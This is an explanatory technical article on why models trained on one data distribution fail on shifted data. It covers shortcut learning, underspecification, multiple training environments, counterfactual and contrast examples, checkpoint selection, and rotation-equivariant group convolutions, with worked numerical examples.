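# Adding task knowledge to fix out-of-distribution failures: rotation invariance, multiple training environments and counterfactual examples

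## Why training data alone does not settle behaviour on new data

In supervised machine learning, a computer fits a model to labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the name of the object in them or chest X-rays paired with a diagnosis. The model is a function with numbers called parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs match the labels. Developers usually set aside some examples at random before training and score the finished model on them.

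A high score on these held-out examples shows that the model predicts well on more data of the same kind, but not which properties of the input its predictions depend on, which matters once the data change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but performed surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well by combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

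Researchers try to prevent such failures by adding knowledge that the training examples do not contain. They can build it into the structure of the network, train on data from several sources while recording which source each example came from, or add edited copies of training examples. The need for this added knowledge is easiest to see in a small example, which requires a few terms.

### Basic terms

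In-distribution (ID) data are collected from the same source and in the same way as the training data. Held-out examples are ID by construction. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution, for example from a new hospital or another type of camera. A shifted test set is a set of labelled OOD data that developers use to score a model after training.

Most training follows empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given $n$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, ERM looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss

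$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model and the loss $\ell$ measures how far its output lies from the label. The sum pools all examples together. No term in it refers to where an example came from, or to inputs unlike those in the training set.

A spurious feature is an input feature, such as the hospital's metal token, that predicts the label in the training data but whose link to the label can change elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. By this definition, calling a correlation spurious is a judgement about data nobody has collected yet, so we cannot establish it by computing the correlation on the pooled training set. An environment, or domain, is a part of the data collected under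 one set of conditions, such as one hospital, camera or writer.

### Two rules that make no errors

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, use the example of birds, which tend to appear in nature, and cars, which tend to appear in cities. In the extreme version, every training photograph of a bird has a natural background and every training photograph of a car shows a street. Two possible rules are the shape rule, which classifies by the object's outline, and the background rule, which labels nature "bird" and a street "car".

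| Photograph | Where it occurs | Shape rule | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird in nature | Training and ID test data | bird | bird |
| Car on a street | Training and ID test data | car | car |
| Bird on a street | Shifted test set | bird | car |
| Car in nature | Shifted test set | car | bird |

Both rules score 100% on the training data and on any held-out sample of it. The shape rule still scores 100% on photographs with the backgrounds swapped, but the background rule scores 0%. The background rule would score about 50% if the shifted test set instead paired objects and backgrounds at random.

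Collecting more photographs of the same kind does not help, because the two rules give the same answer on every such photograph. A larger sample can reveal a small difference in error, but here the difference is exactly zero however many photographs we collect.

Geirhos and colleagues showed the same thing by training a fully connected network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to classify by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers controlled for position. They also point out that using a very large dataset is rarely enough on its own to remove systematic biases like this.

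Real networks seldom follow either rule exactly. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that matched them less and less well, then tested 35 vision models on the images. Accuracy was roughly 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the worst-matched backgrounds than on the best-matched ones. When the researchers removed the object, six representative models still named it correctly from the background in 13.3% of cases on average, out of about a thousand possible classes. These networks depend mainly on the object, but the background also contributes to the answer, and an ID test does not measure how much.

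### Underspecification

This situation is called underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can return many models with equal ID scores that behave differently on OOD data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions and no basis for choosing among them. Similarly, a procedure that responds only to ID performance returns an arbitrary one of the models that perform well on ID data. Even if one of those models has the right structure, training is not guaranteed to find it.

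Even the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, can change how a model behaves on new data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) trained one speech recognizer with six seeds. The resulting word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection.

Teney and colleagues define the underspecification gap as the difference between the information a dataset provides and the information the task requires. For the birds and cars, the gap is the single fact that the labels refer to the object. They also propose a formal degree of underspecification, which is roughly the share of all the models an architecture can express that reach low training and validation loss but disagree with each other on nearly every OOD input. This is more useful as an idea than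 as a quantity to compute, because with only two labels, three models can never all give different answers for the same photograph. In practice, they train several models side by side, force each to depend on different features, and take the number that still predict well as an indication of the gap's size.

A model may depend on a spurious feature even without underspecification. Suppose that fog hides many of the objects, so that shape gives the correct label in only 75% of the photographs, while the background agrees with the label in 85%. The two rules are no longer equally accurate, so ERM selects the one based on background. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because the best possible ID predictor has to use the spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* defines spurious features in a way that covers only structural failures.

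In that 2026 paper, a spurious feature is one that provides information about the label beyond what the core feature provides in training, but not in deployment. The background in the foggy photographs fits this definition if backgrounds are random in deployment. The background in the original photographs does not, because shape already determines the label completely.

Where the problem is a tie, added knowledge should not lower ID accuracy, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that it often need not. In the fog example, moving from the background rule to the shape rule lowers ID accuracy from 85% to 75%, even though it is the right move. A drop in the held-out score therefore does not prove that the added knowledge was wrong. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy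 in real data. Several studies have found that models with higher ID accuracy also tend to have higher OOD accuracy, but Teney, Oh and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the trade-off because they compared too narrow a selection of models.

### Three ways to break the tie

**An architecture that cannot use the feature.** A model is invariant to a transformation $T$ if its output stays the same when $T$ is applied to the input, or $f(T(x)) = f(x)$. A network that receives only the pixels of the object is invariant to every change of background, whatever its parameters, so training cannot produce the background rule. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors at every position, could not have taken the position shortcut with the stars and moons. A related property is equivariance, which means that the output or the internal features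 change in a fixed, known way when the input is transformed. For example, if a network marks the outline of a bird, the outline should turn when the photograph turns.

The benefit of adding task knowledge can depend on where it is applied. Waterbirds, a common test for background dependence, consists of cut-out birds on photographs of land or water, and 95% of its training birds appear on the matching background. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) compared two places to apply a correct mask of the bird. Masking the input gave 97.2% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Masking the network's deep features gave 84.0%, because by that stage each location contains information from the rest of the image.

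Supplying this kind of knowledge requires someone to state exactly what is irrelevant and turn that statement into an operation on the input. This can be laborious for backgrounds. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) trained its masking network on a dataset with labels separating bird from background. Aniraj and colleagues instead learn the regions from ordinary class labels, but someone still has to choose the number of object parts, and if there are too many, some can capture spurious objects. Masking errors are also hard to repair because the classifier cannot recover anything the mask removes.

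Suppose that the foggy photographs come in equal numbers from two countries. The background agrees with the label 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other, while shape gives the correct label 75% of the time in both. In the pooled data, background predicts the label better than shape does (85% against 75%). Treating each country as a separate environment also reveals that background's accuracy varies while shape's stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same percentages in an example about cows on green pastures. They propose a training objective that favours links to the label that are stable across environments. Training on several known environments to predict well in an unseen one is called domain generalization.

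This approach works without anyone naming the spurious feature in advance, but it needs a record of where each example came from, which common practice often destroys. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the original NIST handwriting data came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of the popular MNIST version shuffled it so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers.

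The environments must also differ in how strongly the shortcut predicts the label, while the true relation stays the same. If birds always appear in nature and cars always appear on streets in both countries, the country labels don't help a model separate the object from its background. If the two countries apply the label "bird" differently, the true relation varies too, and a method that discards unstable links may discard it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) meets this requirement by design, with two training environments in which the shortcut's strength varies and a test environment that reverses its link to the label. Whoever collects field data has to judge whether the data meet the requirement. The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) provides several training domains per dataset and an OOD validation set for choosing between models, partly to reduce underspecification.

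A counterfactual example is a copy of an example, edited to change one chosen property and keep the rest the same as far as possible. For a photograph of a bird among trees, a label-flipping edit replaces the bird with a car, keeps the trees and changes the label to "car". A label-preserving edit keeps the bird and its label and replaces the trees with a street. Adding one edited copy of either kind for every original photograph raises the background rule's training error from 0% to 50%, because the rule classifies every original correctly and every copy incorrectly. The shape rule's training error stays at zero, so ordinary ERM now favours it.

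Label-preserving edits are closely related to data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of training examples to the training data. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) applied the idea to a version of Waterbirds in which the background always agrees with the label, as in the example of birds and cars. They first pasted objects onto many random backgrounds and trained an image encoder to represent each object the same way on all of them. They then trained a classifier on the fully correlated data, and it reached over 90% accuracy on the hardest group.

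The editor must know what determines the label. For text, this can be a person with ordinary reading skills. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), people revised documents until they fitted a different label. The edit also has to be complete. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) uses a simple mathematical model to show that an ideal edit changes only the robust features, those that bear on the label. If there are two such features and the editor changes only one, the other keeps its old value under the new label, so the trained model treats it as spurious. The edit should also leave no artefacts. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) swaps backgrounds in Waterbirds by inserting a real photograph of the opposite background type, because the classifier was not trained on blacked-out or blurred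 backgrounds.

### Why the knowledge is specific to the task

No single general preference, such as shape over background, can settle all such cases. Suppose the photographs of birds and cars stay the same, but the task is to tell countryside from city. Every photograph labelled "bird" is now labelled "countryside", and every "car" becomes "city". Only the class names in the training set have changed, yet the background rule is now correct and the shape rule fails on the swapped photographs. A procedure that receives only the images and two arbitrary class numbers must treat both tasks alike, so it cannot classify the swapped photographs correctly in both.

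Realistic tasks also differ in which features a model should use. Background texture is noise when identifying birds, while colour is essential for reading traffic signs. Teney and colleagues note in *Predicting is not Understanding* that prioritising colour or texture over shape would be sensible for traffic signs and for outlining regions in medical images. They add that rotated copies of training images may help a model identify flowers, but not traffic signs, because the direction of an arrow changes a sign's meaning.

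Even within one family of tasks, the right invariance can depend on how fine the classes are. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020) reports that invariance to colour generally helps distinguish broad groups of animals but can hurt for many categories of birds and flowers. A network that ignores colour may therefore be good at separating birds from cars but poor at separating bird species.

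## Setting up a test that exposes the missing knowledge

The right knowledge differs from task to task, so developers have to state what they expect of a model before they can test it. D'Amour and colleagues call an explicit statement of this kind a contract, for example that changing a photograph's background does not change the answer. A stress test is an evaluation that can show that the statement is false. It may compare scores across subgroups of an ordinary test set, score the model on a shifted test set, or modify single examples and check how the output changes.

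Developers need these results before they try any fix. Without a baseline from ordinary training, they cannot tell whether the added knowledge helped.

### Training the same model with different seeds

The simplest check is to train the same pipeline several times, changing only the random seed, confirm that the models have nearly equal ID scores, and then run them all on the stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues examine how much the stress-test scores vary, whether ID scores predict them, and whether the models differ systematically or only through sampling noise. If ID scores did predict stress-test scores, developers could choose the model with the best ID score.

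They applied this procedure in 2020 to image classifiers, medical models and language models. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the figures are out of date. However, Ginjala and colleagues saw the same pattern in a speech recognizer in 2026.

| Pipeline | Models trained | ID result | Stress-test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 50 | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, standard deviation 2.4 points |
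| BiT, a larger classifier with more pretraining | 30 | 86.2% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | 46.2% on images with altered contrast, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| BERT, a language model, matching pronouns to nouns | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | Correlation with the gender balance of occupations from 0.26 to 0.51 |
| BERT, rating the similarity of sentences | 100 | Correlation with human ratings from 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the gender balance of occupations from 0.3 to 0.7 |

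The last column for BERT measures how closely the model's answers followed the real share of women in each occupation in sentences where gender should not have mattered. The link between gender and occupation was strong in some training runs and much weaker in others. Its strength was only weakly related to accuracy on the main task, so a model does not need the stereotype to do well.

The researchers also tested the image classifiers on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. Pairs of ResNet-50 models gave different answers on 50.9% of these photographs, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same classes. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because the models misclassify about three quarters of the ObjectNet photographs and can make different mistakes. However, their accuracies also varied more than randomly distributed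 errors would explain.

The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not easily explain this. Ten models for classifying skin conditions varied in accuracy within each of four skin types, but sampling noise could account for the variation in three of them. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, and four independent tests would produce at least one value that low by chance about one time in nine. The researchers call the skin results exploratory.

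D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 BERT classifiers for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracies fell between 83.4% and 84.4%. Scores varied far more on stress tests that broke known shortcuts, such as relying on shared words, and depended on both the pretraining seed and the seed for the final training stage. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, not an architecture or a learning algorithm. Showing that a method improves OOD accuracy therefore requires training with several seeds, both with and without the method.

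A wide spread in OOD scores among models with equal ID scores is evidence of underspecification. A narrow spread is harder to interpret. If every model fails to the same degree, the spurious feature may be the better predictor in training, as in the foggy photographs. Alternatively, several rules may predict equally well in training, but one may be much easier to learn.

### Forcing models to use different features

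Teney and colleagues demonstrated the problem of an easy rule with collages of a handwritten digit, a house-number digit, a garment and a vehicle. In training, any one of the four small pictures was enough to determine the label. In each of four shifted test sets, only one picture still matched the label and the other three were random. An ordinary network scored 99.8% when the handwritten digit matched the label and about 50%, or chance, on the other sets, because it had learned to use a few pixels of the easiest picture.

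To find the other rules, they train several models side by side and penalize any overlap in what the models use. The penalty relies on the input gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$, which lists how much a model's output changes when each pixel changes slightly. For two models $f_1$ and $f_2$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}=\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\nabla_x f_2(x)\big)=\frac{\big(\nabla_x f_1(x)\cdot\nabla_x f_2(x)\big)^2}{\|\nabla_x f_1(x)\|^2\,\|\nabla_x f_2(x)\|^2}.$$

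The penalty is 1 when the two gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 when they are orthogonal. In the photographs of birds and cars, a shape rule that depends only on the object's pixels and a background rule that depends only on the remaining pixels have orthogonal gradients, so the penalty is 0. Training adds the penalty, over all pairs of models and all training examples, to the usual loss, so each model must still predict the labels well.

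Orthogonality alone is too easy to achieve, because two models can respond to different isolated pixels of the same digit and still give identical answers on every realistic image. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which keeps each gradient close to the directions in which natural images vary. They estimate these directions from unlabelled images, ideally including the kind of data expected at test time. For the collages, they used the unlabelled test images as well as the training images, so the method used information that ordinary training lacked.

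With eight models and only the first penalty, the best accuracy on each test set averaged 63.0%, hardly better than the 62.5% from ordinary training. Adding the second penalty raised this average to 76.2%. Training each model further on the image regions it used most, then combining the best models, raised it to 85.4%. Models trained directly on the test conditions reached 85.5%.

In Camelyon17, a more realistic case, a model must recognise tumour tissue on microscope slides from hospitals absent from training. Teney and colleagues took the internal features of an existing network and retrained only the final classifier. Ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy at the test hospital, with almost no variation across six seeds, so the seed check would not have revealed a problem at this stage. Adding the first penalty produced models with accuracies above and below this figure, and accuracy on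 the training hospitals did not predict which models did well at the test hospital. The best of 12 models from the complete method averaged 82.5%. The network already contained the features needed for a better classifier, but ordinary training had not used them.

The gains were smaller on GQA, a set of questions about images. With three models, the best accuracy on questions with unusual answers rose from 66.5% to 72.5%.

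All these figures are for the best model, chosen with labels from the test distribution. The method produces candidate models, and someone still has to choose between them. Teney and colleagues also warn against using the number of models that succeed at once as a pass-or-fail test, since nearly all tasks are underspecified to some extent.

### When a shifted test set reveals the shortcut

Developers can easily build a shifted test set for birds and cars by swapping the backgrounds. More often, they take data from another hospital, camera or country and hope that the shortcut works less well there, but it may work just as well.

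Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on variants of standard image collections, satellite images and wildlife photographs, among other data. Models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, and the relationship was close to a straight line. Formally, there is a number $a$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ such that every model $f$ satisfies

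$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f))\right|\le\varepsilon .$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. "Accuracy on the line" means that $a$ is positive. Many researchers took this pattern to mean that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. If so, developers could improve OOD accuracy just by improving ID accuracy.

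*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test sets are at fault. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, also bases its criterion for a reliable test on the correlations between the label and non-causal features.

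A small model illustrates such a condition. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Given $y$, a core feature and a spurious feature are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The core feature has mean $y$, and the spurious feature has mean $ky$. In training $k=1$, so both features are equally informative and the best classifier takes the sign of their sum. On test data, where $k$ may differ, its accuracy is $\Phi\big((1+k)/\sqrt{2}\big)$, while a classifier that uses only the core feature has accuracy $\Phi(1)$ for every $k$.

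| Strength of the spurious link in the test data ($k$) | Classifier using both features | Classifier using the core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The core-only classifier scores higher exactly when $k<\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 0.41, so the link must weaken a great deal but need not reverse. If the link has lost only half its strength in the test set, the model that uses the shortcut still scores higher, and a developer who relied on that test would reject the right fix.

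*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a simulation with the same outcome. A regression on all features did better than one on the causal feature alone when the non-causal links stayed the same as in training, and did worse when those links reversed. The paper also notes that the non-causal links barely change in the datasets of an earlier study by Nastl and Hardt.

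The choice of training environments also matters. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in red or green, with colour as the spurious feature. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version with three environments. Colour predicts the label in the same direction in two of them and in the opposite direction in the third. Standard methods scored well on the first two and poorly on the third. Adding another environment with the usual direction left a wide gap between the worst and the median environment. Adding a second reversed environment mostly closed the gap, because the models could now learn about the reversal from training data. A held-out environment therefore tests reliance on colour only if its link between colour and label differs enough from those seen in training.

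*OoD-Bench* (2022) calls this kind of change correlation shift and distinguishes it from diversity shift, which dominates many popular datasets. Training a model on photographs and testing it on sketches is an example of diversity shift. The test is hard, but a low score does not show that the model used a shortcut.

Developers who can annotate the suspected feature can check a test set by measuring how often the feature agrees with the label in the test set and in the training data. Otherwise, they can plot ID against OOD accuracy for many different models. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found accuracy on the line, a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, in most of them. This suggests that these datasets are unsuitable for measuring robustness to spurious features. They also list the few that are suitable and recommend looking for natural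 interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the circumstances in which people collect data.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. If a second hospital's images also show treated patients, a model that relies on the tube will score well on them, and the test won't reveal the problem. The model may then miss the condition in patients who haven't been treated yet.

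### Failures hidden in an average score

A test set may also contain the right examples, but too few for the overall score to reveal a model's reliance on the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut still works on three quarters of the OOD examples and misleads on the rest. Model A, which has the lower ID accuracy, scores 80% where the shortcut works and 70% where it misleads. Model B relies more on the shortcut and scores 90% and 50%. B leads overall by 80% to 77.5%, although it is 20 points worse on the quarter of the data where the shortcut misleads.

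Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such groups without knowing the shortcut. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same ID data and record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly. For a chosen subset size $S$, they then look for the $S$ examples on which OOD accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so they give each example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to minimize

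$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\,\mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2 .$$

The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$. The researchers use one group of models to select the examples and report the correlation for a different group. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation below −0.3.

| Dataset | Full OOD set | Largest subset with a negative correlation | Share |
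|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects, four photo collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects, four artistic styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

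Across models, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so OODSelect does not simply collect difficult or mislabelled images. Selecting images with one family of architectures and testing with another weakened the negative correlation but did not eliminate it.

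These shares do not measure how often a shortcut causes errors, because the search looks for the most unfavourable subset, and models can still answer many images correctly when the correlation across models is negative. The separate group of models guards against a subset that suits only certain models, but both groups see the same images, so the result may not carry over fully to new patients. OODSelect also does not identify the shortcut. For the X-rays, patient records showed that a category of pleural conditions was more common in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). Attempts to automatically describe subsets of ordinary photographs gave inconsistent results.

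Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also mention the possible view that a correlation which holds across the whole OOD set is not spurious. This is reasonable if the model will be used on the same mixture of cases and only the average matters. That average would be of little use to a hospital with many patients of the type the model gets wrong. The researchers have published their subsets, so developers who use these benchmarks can report a separate score on those subsets without training thousands of models.

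Data that are new to the final training stage may not be new to a large pretrained model. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2025) points out that web-scale training sets cover so many domains that they may already include the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) found that pretrained weights can leak information about the test data, most clearly when the test domain resembles ImageNet, the photo collection used for pretraining. Training from scratch would avoid the leak, but many of the usual datasets are too small for that. Developers should at least test on several domains, including some unlike the pretraining data.

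### Contrast sets

Where no natural data break the link, people can make the test examples by hand. A contrast set is a test example plus one or more counterfactual copies. Usually, someone who knows the task makes the copies with small edits that change the label. The photograph of a bird among trees and its copy with a car in the bird's place are one such set. In a film review, changing a few words can turn praise into criticism while the subject, length and style stay the same.

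A set should count as correct only if the model gets every version right. A model that follows the background rule labels both photographs "bird", so it gets half of the images right but none of the pairs. Random guessing between two labels would also get half of the images right, but a quarter of the pairs. Scoring complete sets therefore distinguishes a model that ignores the edit from one that guesses, which ordinary accuracy does not.

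D'Amour and colleagues discuss a broader class of contrastive evaluations, which also includes label-preserving edits. The model's output should stay the same under these edits, a requirement formalized as counterfactual invariance. Contrastive tests locate a failure more precisely than an average score on a new distribution, because the developer knows exactly what changed. However, they cover only the properties that the editors thought of, and a careless edit can leave traces that the model can use as a shortcut. If developers also train on edited examples, the test set should come from different originals and preferably different editors. Otherwise a high score may only show that the model has learned one group's editing habits.

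### Choosing the model

A project usually produces many candidate models, with different seeds and settings. Each training run also saves several checkpoints, or copies of the model at different stages. The rule for choosing among all these models can matter as much as the training method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a selection rule. DomainBed, the paper's testbed for such methods, implements three selection rules.

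| Selection rule | Procedure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | Hold out some examples from every training environment and keep the model with the best score on them | The new environment resembles the training environments closely enough to rank the models in the same order |
| Leave one environment out | Train without one environment, score the model on it, repeat for each environment, choose the settings with the best average and retrain on all of them | The new environment differs from the training environments in the way that they differ from each other |
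| Test-environment validation | Keep the model with the best score on labelled examples from the test environment | Such labels exist before deployment |

In the example of the foggy photographs from two countries, different selection rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the model will be used in a third country, where the background matches the label only 10% of the time and shape is as accurate as before. On validation data from the training countries, the background rule is 85% accurate and the shape rule 75%. Leaving out one country at a time gives the same averages and the same wrong choice, because neither country resembles the third. The shape rule scores higher only on labelled photographs from the third country, by 75% to 10%.

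When there are only two environments, leaving one out also means that each training run has a single environment, so a method that compares environments has nothing to compare. Test-environment validation avoids these problems, but developers should not present its result as a score on an unseen environment. They should also use different examples for choosing the model and for reporting its accuracy. A small number of labels may be enough to choose the model. On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues held out 1% of the test hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, and found a correlation of 0.9987 between accuracy on these images and accuracy on the test set.

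Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, study how much developers can improve checkpoint selection without test labels. They prove that no rule limited to the training environments can always pick the most accurate checkpoint. Suppose two checkpoints disagree about one input, and the test environment contains only that input. Either checkpoint could be right, and the training data would be the same in both cases, so no rule can be sure of choosing correctly in both. A rule can still work well if the possible shifts are limited.

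Liu and colleagues tested one such rule on 540 training runs, covering three datasets, five training methods and four held-out environments per dataset. Each run had 51 checkpoints. The usual rule keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy on the training environments. Their alternative picks the checkpoint with the most reliable probabilities from those within half a percentage point of that accuracy, again measuring reliability on the training environments. Probabilities are reliable if, for example, answers given 80% probability are right about 80% of the time.

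The researchers developed the rule on one dataset, PACS, and evaluated it on the 360 runs from the other two. On average, the probabilities in the unseen environment became slightly more reliable. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.21 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.06 to +0.50, so the study does not establish a gain. Over all 540 runs, the new rule chose a less accurate checkpoint than the usual rule in 118 cases, and in 76 of these the loss was at least one percentage point.

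The limit on validation accuracy was essential. Without it, the researchers chose checkpoints only by how well the probabilities matched actual accuracy, and this rule picked the untrained model in about 95% of runs on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects. Accuracy in the unseen environment was then around 2%.

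## How to build rotation invariance into a network

Objects seen from directly above, such as insects or houses, can appear at any angle. Developers who know that orientation does not affect the label can design a network whose output cannot depend on orientation.

### Groups, invariance and equivariance

A transformation group is a set of transformations in which applying any two in succession gives a member of the set, and every member has an inverse in the set. Rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group called $C_4$. Rotations of up to 30° in either direction do not form a group, because two 20° rotations make a 40° rotation.

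Let $gx$ be the input $x$ after a transformation $g$ from the group. In this notation, invariance means that $f(gx)=f(x)$ for every $g$ and $x$, and equivariance means that

$$f(gx)=\rho(g)f(x).$$

Here $\rho(g)$ is a known transformation of the output that depends only on $g$. Invariance is the special case in which $\rho(g)$ changes nothing.

If a classifier is exactly invariant to rotation and rotation never changes the correct label, the classifier is as accurate on rotated copies of a test set as on the originals. Other changes that accompany the rotation, such as a new camera, can still lower its accuracy.

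Equivariance also carries over from layer to layer. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are equivariant, then $f_2(f_1(gx))=f_2(\rho_1(g)f_1(x))=\rho_2(g)f_2(f_1(x))$. Designers can therefore check each layer separately.

### A group convolution for quarter-turns

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds the products. Shifting the image shifts the resulting map, but rotating the image generally produces different numbers. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) solved this by applying every filter in all its rotated forms.

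Turning the patch $\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$ counterclockwise by 90° gives $\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$. The table shows the results of applying the filter $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$ to both patches, with the filter turned counterclockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.

| Filter turned by | Filter | Response to the original patch | Response to the turned patch |
|---|---|---|---|
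| 0° | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1 − 4 = −3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| 90° | $\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| 180° | $\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 270° | $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$ | 2 − 3 = −1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

The responses change from (−3, 1, 3, −1) to (−1, −3, 1, 3). Each number moves one place to the right, and the last moves to the front. In this example, $\rho(g)$ is that shift. On a full image, the layer produces four maps, one per filter orientation. When the image rotates, each map rotates with it and the maps change places in the same way.

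In general, the first layer computes

$$[x\star\psi](g)=\sum_{y}x(y)\,\psi(g^{-1}y),$$

where $y$ runs over the pixels, $\psi$ is the filter, and $g$ runs over every combination of a shift and a quarter-turn. An ordinary convolution uses the same formula with shifts only.

The next layer has to combine the four orientation channels without losing this pattern. It can do so if its weights depend only on the difference between two orientations. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, use the rule

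$$y[r]=\sum_{s=0}^{3}W[(s-r)\bmod 4]\;x[s],$$

where $x[s]$ is the input channel for orientation $s$ and $y[r]$ is the output channel for orientation $r$. With weights $W=(1,2,0,0)$, each output is its own channel plus twice the next one. The original patch gives (−1, 7, 1, −7) and the turned patch gives (−7, −1, 7, 1), so the list has again moved one place. Setting negative numbers to zero, as many networks do between layers, gives (0, 7, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 7, 1). Any function applied to each number separately preserves the shift. Adding a different constant to each channel would break it, so the four channels must share one bias term.

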